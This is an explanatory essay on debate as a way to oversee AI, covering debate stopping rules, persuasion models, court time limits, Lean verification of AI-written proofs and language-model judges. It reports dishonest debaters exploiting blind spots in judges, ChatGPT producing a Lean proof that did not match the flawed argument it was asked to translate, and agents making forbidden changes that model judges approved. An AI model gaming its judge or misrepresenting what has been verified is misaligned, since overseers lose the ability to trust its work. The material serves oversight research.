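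Irving and colleagues intended a debate to end when a debater resigns because it no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. They don't let the judge stop the debate on feeling sure, because in their holiday example the judge could have felt sure after several turns, each time about a different destination. A resignation is some evidence about who is right, whereas a time limit may only leave the last speaker's point unanswered. But a dishonest debater may never resign. The forum post *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* points out that if such a debater can argue forever, a human judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play.

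Irving and colleagues measured the advantage of having the last word in a small experiment with a machine judge. Two programs argued about which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge couldn't see the image, so the programs took turns revealing single pixels, which they could not misreport. The table shows how often the honest program won.

| Pixels revealed | Liar's answer | Honest program moves first | Honest program moves last |
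|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Left open | 51.0% | 68.4% |
| 4 | Fixed in advance | 83.8% | 86.7% |
| 6 | Left open | 67.4% | 81.5% |
| 6 | Fixed in advance | 87.4% | 90.4% |

Moving last gave a debater an advantage of 14 to 17 percentage points when the liar could leave its answer open, but only about three when the liar had to name a wrong digit beforehand. The honest program lost about 15 points when the debate was shortened from six pixels to four, but only about four points if the liar had named its digit first. Debates in words may turn out differently, but these results suggest that debaters should state their answers before a short debate begins.

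### Proving that a question is too deep

Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, provided it can defend the admission against its opponent. They illustrate this with two small game trees. In both, Alice wants a high score and Bob a low one. Alice starts by going left or right. If she goes left, Bob chooses a final score of 7 or 2. If she goes right, he can either end the game at a fixed score or let Alice choose between 5 and 1. The fixed score is 4 in the first tree and 10 in the second.

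With best play, the first game ends at 4 and the second at 5. Bob claims that the score will be at most 4, and the debate allows only two moves.

In the first tree, Bob can prove his claim in time. If Alice goes left, he takes the 2, and if she goes right, he takes the 4. A third move is possible, but it doesn't affect the result, so Alice can't successfully argue that the question is too deep.

In the second tree, Alice goes right. Bob can't take the 10 without refuting himself, so he hands the move back and the debate stops. Alice has shown that two moves are too few to establish Bob's claim. With one more move, she would have taken the 5 and proved him wrong.

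A small change to the second tree shows why a default verdict is unreliable here. Suppose Alice's final choice is between 3 and 1 instead of 5 and 1. Best play now gives a score of 3, so Bob is right, whereas Alice was right in the original tree. The first two moves are the same and the debate stops at the same place, so a default verdict for either player would be wrong in one of the trees, while "not decidable within two moves" is correct in both.

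The same test works for longer games. If the limit is 100 moves, Alice can claim that the game will take too long to resolve, then try to delay her defeat while Bob tries to win quickly. If he wins within 100 moves, he has refuted her claim. Showing that a long game is possible isn't enough. Professional games of Go rarely last more than 400 moves, although researchers have constructed games that last more than 10^47. The test also depends on Bob's skill, because a judge who sees only the moves can't tell whether he had no quick win or overlooked one.

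In the holiday debate, Alice could argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that Alice can't counter with an advantage of Alaska that the judge considers incomparable to it.

Irving and colleagues worry that the best strategy might be to argue on every question that nobody can know anything for certain, which would make debate useless. Whether this happens depends largely on the reward. Suppose a win is worth 1 point, a loss nothing, and a successful plea of ignorance 0.9. A debater with an 80% chance of winning would then plead ignorance if it was sure the plea would succeed. If the plea were worth only 0.3, a debater with a 40% chance of winning would still give a firm answer. Developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance too often, but they might miss cases where a debater should have admitted ignorance and its opponent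 was unable to show it.

### Two facts out of five

A judge who will hear only part of the evidence can also choose the rule that makes the best use of it. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a listener who wants to side with the debater favoured by most of five facts. Each fact is equally likely to favour either debater. The debaters know all five, cannot lie, and can raise only facts in their own favour. The listener hears at most two facts and announces in advance which combinations will win.

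In one example, Alice argues for television channel A and Bob for channel B. For each weekday, an expert has written a report on which channel has the better programmes. The five reports can come out in 32 ways, and Alice should win in 16 of them.

Suppose Alice and Bob each quote one report and the judge counts the reports quoted for each side. The count is tied at one each unless every report favours the same side. If ties go to Bob, Alice wins only one of the 16 cases she should win, so the judge is wrong in 15 cases out of 32, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. Other rules do much better with the same amount of evidence.

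| Rule | Wrong verdicts out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Each quotes one day, and ties go to Bob | 15 |
| Alice alone speaks, and wins with any two days | 10 |
| Alice alone speaks, and needs two neighbouring days | 5 |
| Alice alone speaks, and needs two days from Monday to Wednesday, or both Thursday and Friday | 4 |
| Both speak at the same time, under the best rule | 5 |
| Alice speaks first and Bob replies, under the best rule | 3 |

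The rule with four wrong verdicts works because it splits the week into two groups. If at least three days favour Alice, two of them must be in the same group, so she never loses a case she should win. She wins wrongly only when exactly two days favour her and both are in the same group, which can happen in four ways.

When Bob can reply, the best rule gives each opening its own list of good answers.

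| Alice quotes | Bob wins only if he quotes |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Alice wins wrongly if only Monday and Tuesday favour her, or only Wednesday and Thursday. Bob wins wrongly if Monday, Wednesday and Friday favour Alice, because he then has an answer to each.

Under this rule, Friday is a good answer to Tuesday but not to Monday, although all five reports carry equal weight, because the judge can also infer from Bob's reply what he could not say. If Alice quotes Monday and Bob answers with Wednesday, he presumably didn't have Tuesday, which would have won him the debate. Monday and Tuesday then favour Alice, and Wednesday favours Bob. She is right if at least one of the two remaining days favours her, which has a probability of 75%. If Bob does answer with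 Tuesday, the probability that she is right is only 20%, because she would have opened with a day he couldn't answer if she had one.

Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule contains some pair of facts in which neither is a good answer to the other. Here, Monday and Wednesday are such a pair. In the later *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, they ask whether a judge who announced this rule would still want to follow it after hearing the arguments. The judge would, and the probabilities of 75% and 20% suggest why. But the game has another equilibrium, in which the judge is wrong in seven cases.

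People seem to have some intuition for this kind of inference. When Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether Wednesday or Thursday was the better answer to Tuesday, about 69% chose Wednesday. Another 38 students had to choose a city where education had improved, to answer evidence that it had got worse in Bangkok, and half chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. These surveys were small, and a preference for nearby answers is much cruder than the table above.

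Real judges probably need a rule they can state in ordinary words. For the five cities, one such rule is that Bob must answer a Far Eastern city with another, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule leads to seven wrong verdicts. If Alice instead speaks alone and must name two cities from the same group, there are only four. So if the judge can use only simple rules, a second fact from the same speaker may be more useful than a reply from the opponent.

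Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a procedure that never gives the wrong result. Alice names three days that she says favour her, and Bob wins only if he can show that one of them favours him. This is a small version of the single-step challenge, and the judge checks at most one report. Glazer and Rubinstein set it aside because they wanted to study how one argument can counter another, but it is the better design for a judge with little time, as long as Bob knows the facts.

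Wrong verdicts can also be concentrated in a few situations, which a count of them does not show. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) defines two standards for a debate in which both sides play optimally. One limits the average error over all possible situations, and the other limits the error in each one. The best rule for the television debate has an average error of 3/32, or about 9%, but it always gives the wrong verdict in three situations. A dishonest debater who could influence which questions come up would look for those three situations.

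### One fact to check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) drops the assumption that speakers can't lie. A single speaker makes a claim that depends on two facts, and the listener has time to check only one. For example, a job applicant describes two earlier jobs, and the hiring manager can interview only one of the former employers.

Suppose the applicant's performance in each job is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and the employer wants to hire if the two numbers add up to at least 1. If the employer ignores what the applicant says and always checks the first job, the best rule makes the wrong decision a quarter of the time. If the applicant chooses which job the employer checks, and the employer hires only if that number is at least 2/3, the error falls to a sixth. No other rule does better. Letting the applicant put the stronger job forward helps,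 but the employer has to raise the standard because the applicant will hide the weaker one.

In other cases the listener should choose at random. Suppose a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to investigate only one. Each witness gave one of three possible accounts, and all nine combinations are equally likely. The lawyer has to say what each witness said, and the judge tosses a coin to decide whom to investigate. If the accounts differ, the lawyer can tell the truth and always pass the check. If they agree, as they do in three of the nine combinations, the lawyer has to misreport one, and the judge catches this half the time. The judge is therefore wrong in one case in six, compared with two in nine under the best rule without a coin.

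The same model helps decide where to place the burden of proof. Let d be the share of claims that are justified. Rejecting every claim unheard is wrong in a share d of cases, and checking one fact at random is wrong in at most (1 − d)/2. Whatever d is, at least one of these methods is wrong in no more than a third of cases. Rejecting everything has the lower limit on errors when fewer than a third of claims are justified, and random checking has the lower limit when more than a third are. A default against the claimant therefore makes most sense for kinds of claims that are rarely justified.

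Defaults can also distort how much weight arguments carry. Spiegler's *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias* models debates over several issues and finds that arguments against an option have more effect than arguments for one. In this model, some objections that apply to both the status quo and a sweeping reform still settle the debate in favour of the status quo.

### Hours and pages in court

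Courts have long used default verdicts. In a civil case, the claimant usually has to show that the claim is more likely true than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced when the trial ends. A limit on the time for presenting evidence can therefore decide a case. According to *The Trouble with Trial Time Limits* (Engstrom, 2018), such limits were unheard of in American civil trials before 1977 and very rare in the 1980s, but are now broadly accepted.

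Some courts run trials with a chess clock, as arbitration tribunals often do. LaRoche and Salter (2022), in *Time for time limited trials*, explain that each side decides how to use its time and loses the right to present evidence when that time runs out, unless the judge makes an exception. The two sides don't have to get equal time.

Federal appeals also have length limits. At the time of Engstrom's article, each side's main brief could run to 13,000 words and a reply to 6,500, and many cases in one circuit got only 10 to 20 minutes of oral argument per side. Two full main briefs and a reply total 32,500 words, or about two and a quarter hours of reading at 238 words a minute.

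There is little evidence on how time limits affect trial verdicts. Engstrom describes the data on their drawbacks and benefits as partial and fragmentary. Appeals seldom add evidence, because a party has to show both that the trial judge abused discretion and that the limit harmed its case. Gorton, a federal judge who defends time limits, reports that he has never cut off a lawyer in the middle of questioning a witness, but this doesn't show whether lawyers dropped useful witnesses to stay within the limit.

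Evidence on written arguments is better. Sisk and Heise (2015), in *"Too Many Notes"?*, examined a random sample of civil appeals that the Ninth Circuit decided from 2010 to 2013, when main briefs were limited to 14,000 words. Of the 816 votes by individual judges, 34.4% were to overturn at least part of the decision. Winning appellants' briefs averaged 10,355 words and losing ones 8,776, even though judges often tell lawyers to keep briefs short. Appellants who wrote fewer than 3,000 words always lost, while those who wrote between 10,001 and 11,000 won nearly 55% of the votes. The relationship held after they accounted for the type of case and the lawyers' experience. Length made no clear difference for the side defending the decision.

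Sisk and Heise think it would be absurd to conclude that extra words win appeals. They argue that complex cases are more likely to contain an error worth correcting and also take longer to explain. In *Inputs and Outputs on Appeal* (2020), Samaha, Heise and Sisk extended the research to three federal appeal courts and again found no evidence that short briefs are more persuasive. A better test of word limits would compare similar appeals before and after the limit fell from 14,000 to 13,000 words, because the cut applied to simple and complex cases alike.

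Supporters of time limits argue that limits force each side to lead with its strongest points. Engstrom accepts that a limit lets the lawyers, who know the case best, decide what to cut, but suspects that some treat it as a target and use more time than they otherwise would. Theory only partly supports the claim that limits bring out the strongest points. The job applicant does best by pointing to the stronger job, but in *Selected Facts*, a later model of a speaker who can reveal only some of the evidence, the speaker doesn't always choose the strongest fact. The listener then has to allow for the possibility that the case is better than it sounds.

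The opposite argument is that limits favour whoever needs fewer words. Someone can call a study fraudulent in one sentence, but defending it may take a page. Irving and colleagues' rules reduce this advantage, because a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case. In competitive debating, by contrast, judges penalise a side that leaves any argument unanswered, so ten weak points can use up the other side's time. The one-flaw rule is harder to apply when a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters then state their confidence in each piece, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater has overstated it.

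The appeals data fit the second argument better, though they don't prove it. Appellants have to overcome judges' tendency to let decisions stand, and Sisk and Heise warn that a lower word limit may hurt appellants more than their opponents. In a debate with a default verdict, a tight limit would similarly disadvantage the side with the burden of proof. Giving that side more words, as chess-clock trials allow, would offset some of the disadvantage. But it would also give a dishonest debater with the burden more room to obscure a flaw, so the opponent should still have the last word.

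## What a machine can read on the judge's behalf

A word limit keeps the judge from reading part of a case. A program could read that part instead, if the judge had good reason to trust it. Very reliable programs of this kind exist for claims that people can state in a formal language. For most other claims, the usual substitute is a language model, whose mistakes are much harder to rule out.

### Checking every step

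A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Many of the AI proofs of 2026 use one called Lean, which Microsoft developed in the early 2010s.

A Lean file might claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, defining an even number as twice some whole number. If the two numbers are 2m and 2n, their sum is 2m + 2n, which equals 2(m + n) by the distributive law. The proof therefore gives m + n as the number whose double is the sum. Lean checks each step against the rule it cites. If the file gave m + n + 1 instead, the double would be too large by two, and Lean would reject the proof.

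Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* describes how Lean divides this work. A large component translates the shortcuts that people and AI systems write into a very basic language, and a small one, the kernel, checks the translation step by step. If the kernel works, no fault in the large component or in the AI system that wrote the proof can get a false theorem accepted. Programmers have also written the kernel in several programming languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another.

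The kernel checks every step, so no opponent has to point out the bad one. A longer proof takes more computing time but no more human attention. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude and published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. A person reading 238 words a minute would need about 1,500 eight-hour days to read it once, assuming ten words a line. One independent checker checked it in 28 minutes using 80 parallel threads. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two other checkers that accepted it have been formally proven unable to accept an incorrect proof.

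### From sixteen years to one day

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal balls cannot be stacked more densely than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with extensive computer calculations. The journal *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to twelve referees, who said after four years that they were 99% sure it was correct. But they could not certify the whole proof, The Indian Express recounts in *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, so Hales decided to have a computer check it. He announced the project in January 2003 and finished in August 2014. The project took nearly three times as long as the refereeing because people first had to write out every step in a formal language.

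Other proofs are formal from the start. In 2016 the computer scientists Heule, Kullmann and Marek proved that one can colour the whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Anyone can check the first claim by looking at a colouring that works. For the second, a program had to rule out 2^7825 colourings, and its proof filled almost 200 terabytes. At one byte per character and six characters per word, a person would need about 260,000 years to read it without a break.

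A second program checked that proof, but only as a proof about a logical formula. A person still had to check that the formula expressed the question about colours. That was easy, because the formula has only two conditions for each triple, that its numbers aren't all red and that they aren't all blue. A few lines of code can generate the whole list.

AI systems can now do the translation that took Hales more than eleven years. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 statement about how long a wave can stay sharply focused. The proof had been translated into Lean by the next day. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced the result, describes the company's manuscripts as a form of raw research data that experts have yet to turn into understanding.

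| Proof | What a reader would face | Human check | Time from proof to machine check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | Hundreds of pages, plus calculations | Twelve referees, four years, "99%" sure | 16 years |
| Pythagorean triples | Almost 200 terabytes | Impossible | Checked before publication |
| Local smoothing | A paper written by AI | Experts began work after publication | One day |

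### What a person still has to read

A week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published four questions to ask about any proof verified in Lean. Xataka reports how people answered them for that proof.

| Question | How people answered it |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement the right one? | They read a one-line definition that Alpöge had not written |
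| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | A program called Comparator compared the two |
| Does it exploit a fault in Lean? | Several kernels checked it |

Programs can answer the last three questions, but a reader must answer the first. *The Lean Language Reference* says Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

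A small slip in formalising a statement can make it trivial to prove. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might formalise it as "for every even number n above 2, there are numbers p and q such that, if both are prime, they add up to n", with an "if" where there should be an "and". This version is true simply because p can be 4, which isn't prime, so the condition "if both are prime" never applies. Lean would accept a proof of a line or two, but that proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture.

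Definitions can cause the same trouble. Suppose a bank wants a proof that its software never lets an account fall below zero, and a programmer defines the balance as a natural number. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so Lean evaluates 3 − 5 as 0. The theorem that the balance never falls below zero is then correct and easy to prove, even if the real software lets customers overdraw.

The reader also has to look at the axioms, the statements that the proof takes for granted. A file that assumed the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could prove it in one line. Comparator guards against this. According to its page on Reservoir, an index of Lean software, the person checking a proof supplies a file with the trusted statement and a list of permitted axioms. The example there permits three axioms, all standard in Lean. One of them allows a proof to choose an element from any collection that isn't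 empty.

In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), Kim Morrison advises people who publish AI-generated proofs to make the reading easier by putting the bare claim in its own file, with few or no new definitions. Every term then comes from Mathlib, the shared library of formal mathematics, whose definitions experts have already reviewed. For one OpenAI release of ten results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* counts twelve formal statements to read instead of 249 pages. A mathematician quoted on skybrian-links refused to read a 12-page AI-generated argument and asked for a Lean version, which arrived four hours later and ran to 1,076 lines. Compiling it and checking that it stated the right claim in Mathlib's terms took less than five minutes.

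Any judge has time for a five-minute check, but someone has to do it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, 42% of them with a complete Lean proof. Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Even experts can disagree about whether a theorem is the one that was announced. OpenAI described one of its results as part of a million-dollar prize problem, which is to show that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics rests on sound mathematics. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects that the kind of existence OpenAI proved doesn't meet the problem's official description unless the proof also establishes further properties. Both sides can accept every line of the Lean code and still disagree about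 what that description requires, so a human has to judge that question.

(The same gap exists outside mathematics. Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022), in *State of the Art Report*, survey methods for checking that a rented computer ran a program correctly, and none of these methods tests whether it was the right program to run.)

### A checked theorem with an unchecked argument

A Lean proof also may not support the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. When asked to translate this argument into Lean, ChatGPT instead used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and the result compiled.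 Someone who saw only the written proof and was told that Lean had accepted the translation would have trusted a false argument.

They found similar differences in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. One step in the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The corresponding step in Lean uses five, so it proves something weaker. The theorem itself is not in doubt. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

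Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every possible mathematical text, so no program can guarantee a faithful translation in general. This worst-case result doesn't prevent a person from comparing one short statement with its formal version, but it gives good reason to base a verdict on the statement and ignore the accompanying prose. If Alice submits a Lean proof in a debate, the judge should read the statement it proves and treat her written explanation as unchecked.

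### Correct, but not understood

A proof can now pass every check before anyone understands it, whereas referees used to learn how a proof worked while checking it. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the mathematicians interviewed believed the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper was correct but had learned very little from it. Understanding may come later, as it did with a 49-page AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis. A few weeks after the proof's release, the mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

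The programme committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, observes in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference has changed its rules in response. Authors and reviewers may both use AI, but every submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and nobody may submit more than five.

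Submissions to the conference still roughly doubled, from about 800 for each of the two previous conferences to 1,665 on the public list in November 2026. If each video lasted ten minutes, watching them all would take 278 hours. A proof checker can save reviewers the time they spent looking for errors, but a person still has to judge whether an author understands the paper. A video is also weaker evidence than a formal proof, since an author can rehearse an explanation that an AI system wrote.

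A judge can decide whether a theorem is true without this understanding, but needs it to decide whether the theorem applies to a particular bridge or drug, because that depends on how well the theorem's assumptions fit the case.

### Machines that predict the judge

Nobody can write a Lean statement that captures whether a study's flaws are serious or whether a contract is fair. Irving and colleagues expected that people wouldn't have time to judge every debate about such questions during training, so they suggested training a model on human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. They thought the model could be less capable than the debaters because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Researchers can measure how well the model matches people by showing both the same debates.

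This test measures how often a machine judge agrees with people, including when they are wrong. In the October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges were right 58% of the time after a debate. A machine judge that predicted all their verdicts would be right equally often.

Training makes the comparison less reliable too. Debaters rewarded by a machine judge will learn whatever arguments persuade it, including some that would not persuade a person. A machine judge that initially agreed with people may therefore disagree with them as training continues, so researchers need to keep comparing its verdicts with theirs on new debates.

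Developers often skip the training and ask a general-purpose language model for a verdict. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested this practice on 2,160 simulated conversations in which an AI agent served customers of an airline or a shop. The agent could change bookings and orders, but company policy sometimes required it to refuse. A language model read each conversation and passed or failed the agent.

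The software gave the model only the beginning and end of transcripts longer than 12,000 characters (about 2,000 words), and at most 600 characters of each reply from the company's database.

The model gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it judged a conversation twice. But its verdicts matched the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, only 56.2% of the time. Consistency is poor evidence of accuracy, since even a judge that passed every conversation would be perfectly consistent.

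Two people labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 in which the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against policy. The model approved all 11, perhaps because the conversations were polite and ended smoothly. Im then repeated the test with complete transcripts and other models.

| Judge, with the complete transcript | Forbidden changes passed, out of 11 | Correct conversations failed, out of 55 |
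|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with the policy document | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with the policy document | 0 | 40 |
| A fixed rule, with no language model | 0 | 2 |

The fixed rule only checks whether the agent made a change when the task called for one and left things alone when it didn't. It did well because someone had already recorded, for every task, whether a change was called for. When one was, the rule can't tell whether the agent made the right change. All these models are older than the best ones of late 2026, so the error rates are probably out of date, but the warning about self-agreement doesn't depend on which model is used.

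Cutting the transcripts barely affected the weakest judge, which missed the forbidden changes even when it had the full text. Cutting text had a larger effect in another part of the experiment, where a second model checked the request before the agent changed an order. That model used a digest that kept only the first 800 characters of each message. In one conversation, the order's status began at character 950 of a message, and the checking model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly on the ground that nothing confirmed the status.

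If a machine judge sees only part of a record, either debater can quote the missing line, provided that software confirms the quote is genuine. This should work better than showing the judge only a fixed excerpt, because the debaters know which line matters.

### Checking a sample of verdicts

No kernel can check a machine judge's reasoning about a contract, so people have to compare some of its verdicts with their own. Suppose the judge decides 100,000 debates, and people recheck 300 chosen at random and find no mistakes. As with the random checks in Chen and colleagues' systems, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and the total number of debates hardly matters. If the error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no mistakes in 300 debates would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At ten minutes each, the checks take 50 hours.

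An error rate just under 1% would still mean almost 1,000 wrong verdicts, and ruling out rarer errors quickly becomes expensive.

| Error rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Checks needed, if none finds a mistake | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 hours |

If a dishonest debater had found a trick that worked in one debate in 10,000, the sample of 300 would have only a 3% chance of including an example.

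These figures assume that the people who recheck the verdicts are always right. Suppose instead that they are wrong 10% of the time, independently of the machine. They would then disagree with a perfect machine judge in 10% of debates. If the machine erred 1% of the time, they would disagree with it in 10.8%. Telling these two machines apart reliably would take about 11,000 checks, even if everyone knew that the human error rate was exactly 10%. Such error rates are realistic, since Im's two annotators at first agreed on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in 84% of conversations, and on whether it had followed the policy in only 65%.

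People can get more from their time by checking suspicious verdicts more often. Suppose a second machine judge disagrees with the first on 5,000 of the 100,000 debates, and people recheck 150 of those and 150 of the rest. If the first judge was wrong in 30 of the 150 disputed debates, it is probably wrong in about 1,000 of the 5,000. If people find no errors in the 150 undisputed ones, they can only rule out an error rate above 2%, or 1,900 wrong verdicts out of 95,000. They need to check undisputed debates too, because those include every mistake that both machines share.

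Testing a machine judge on questions with known answers avoids the problem of human error. Researchers could have debaters argue in ordinary prose about mathematical statements already proved or disproved in Lean, then compare the machine judge's verdicts with the known answers. They could run thousands of these tests without any human verdicts. But a machine judge that does well on mathematics may still misjudge contracts, so people would need to recheck a sample of its verdicts on contracts.
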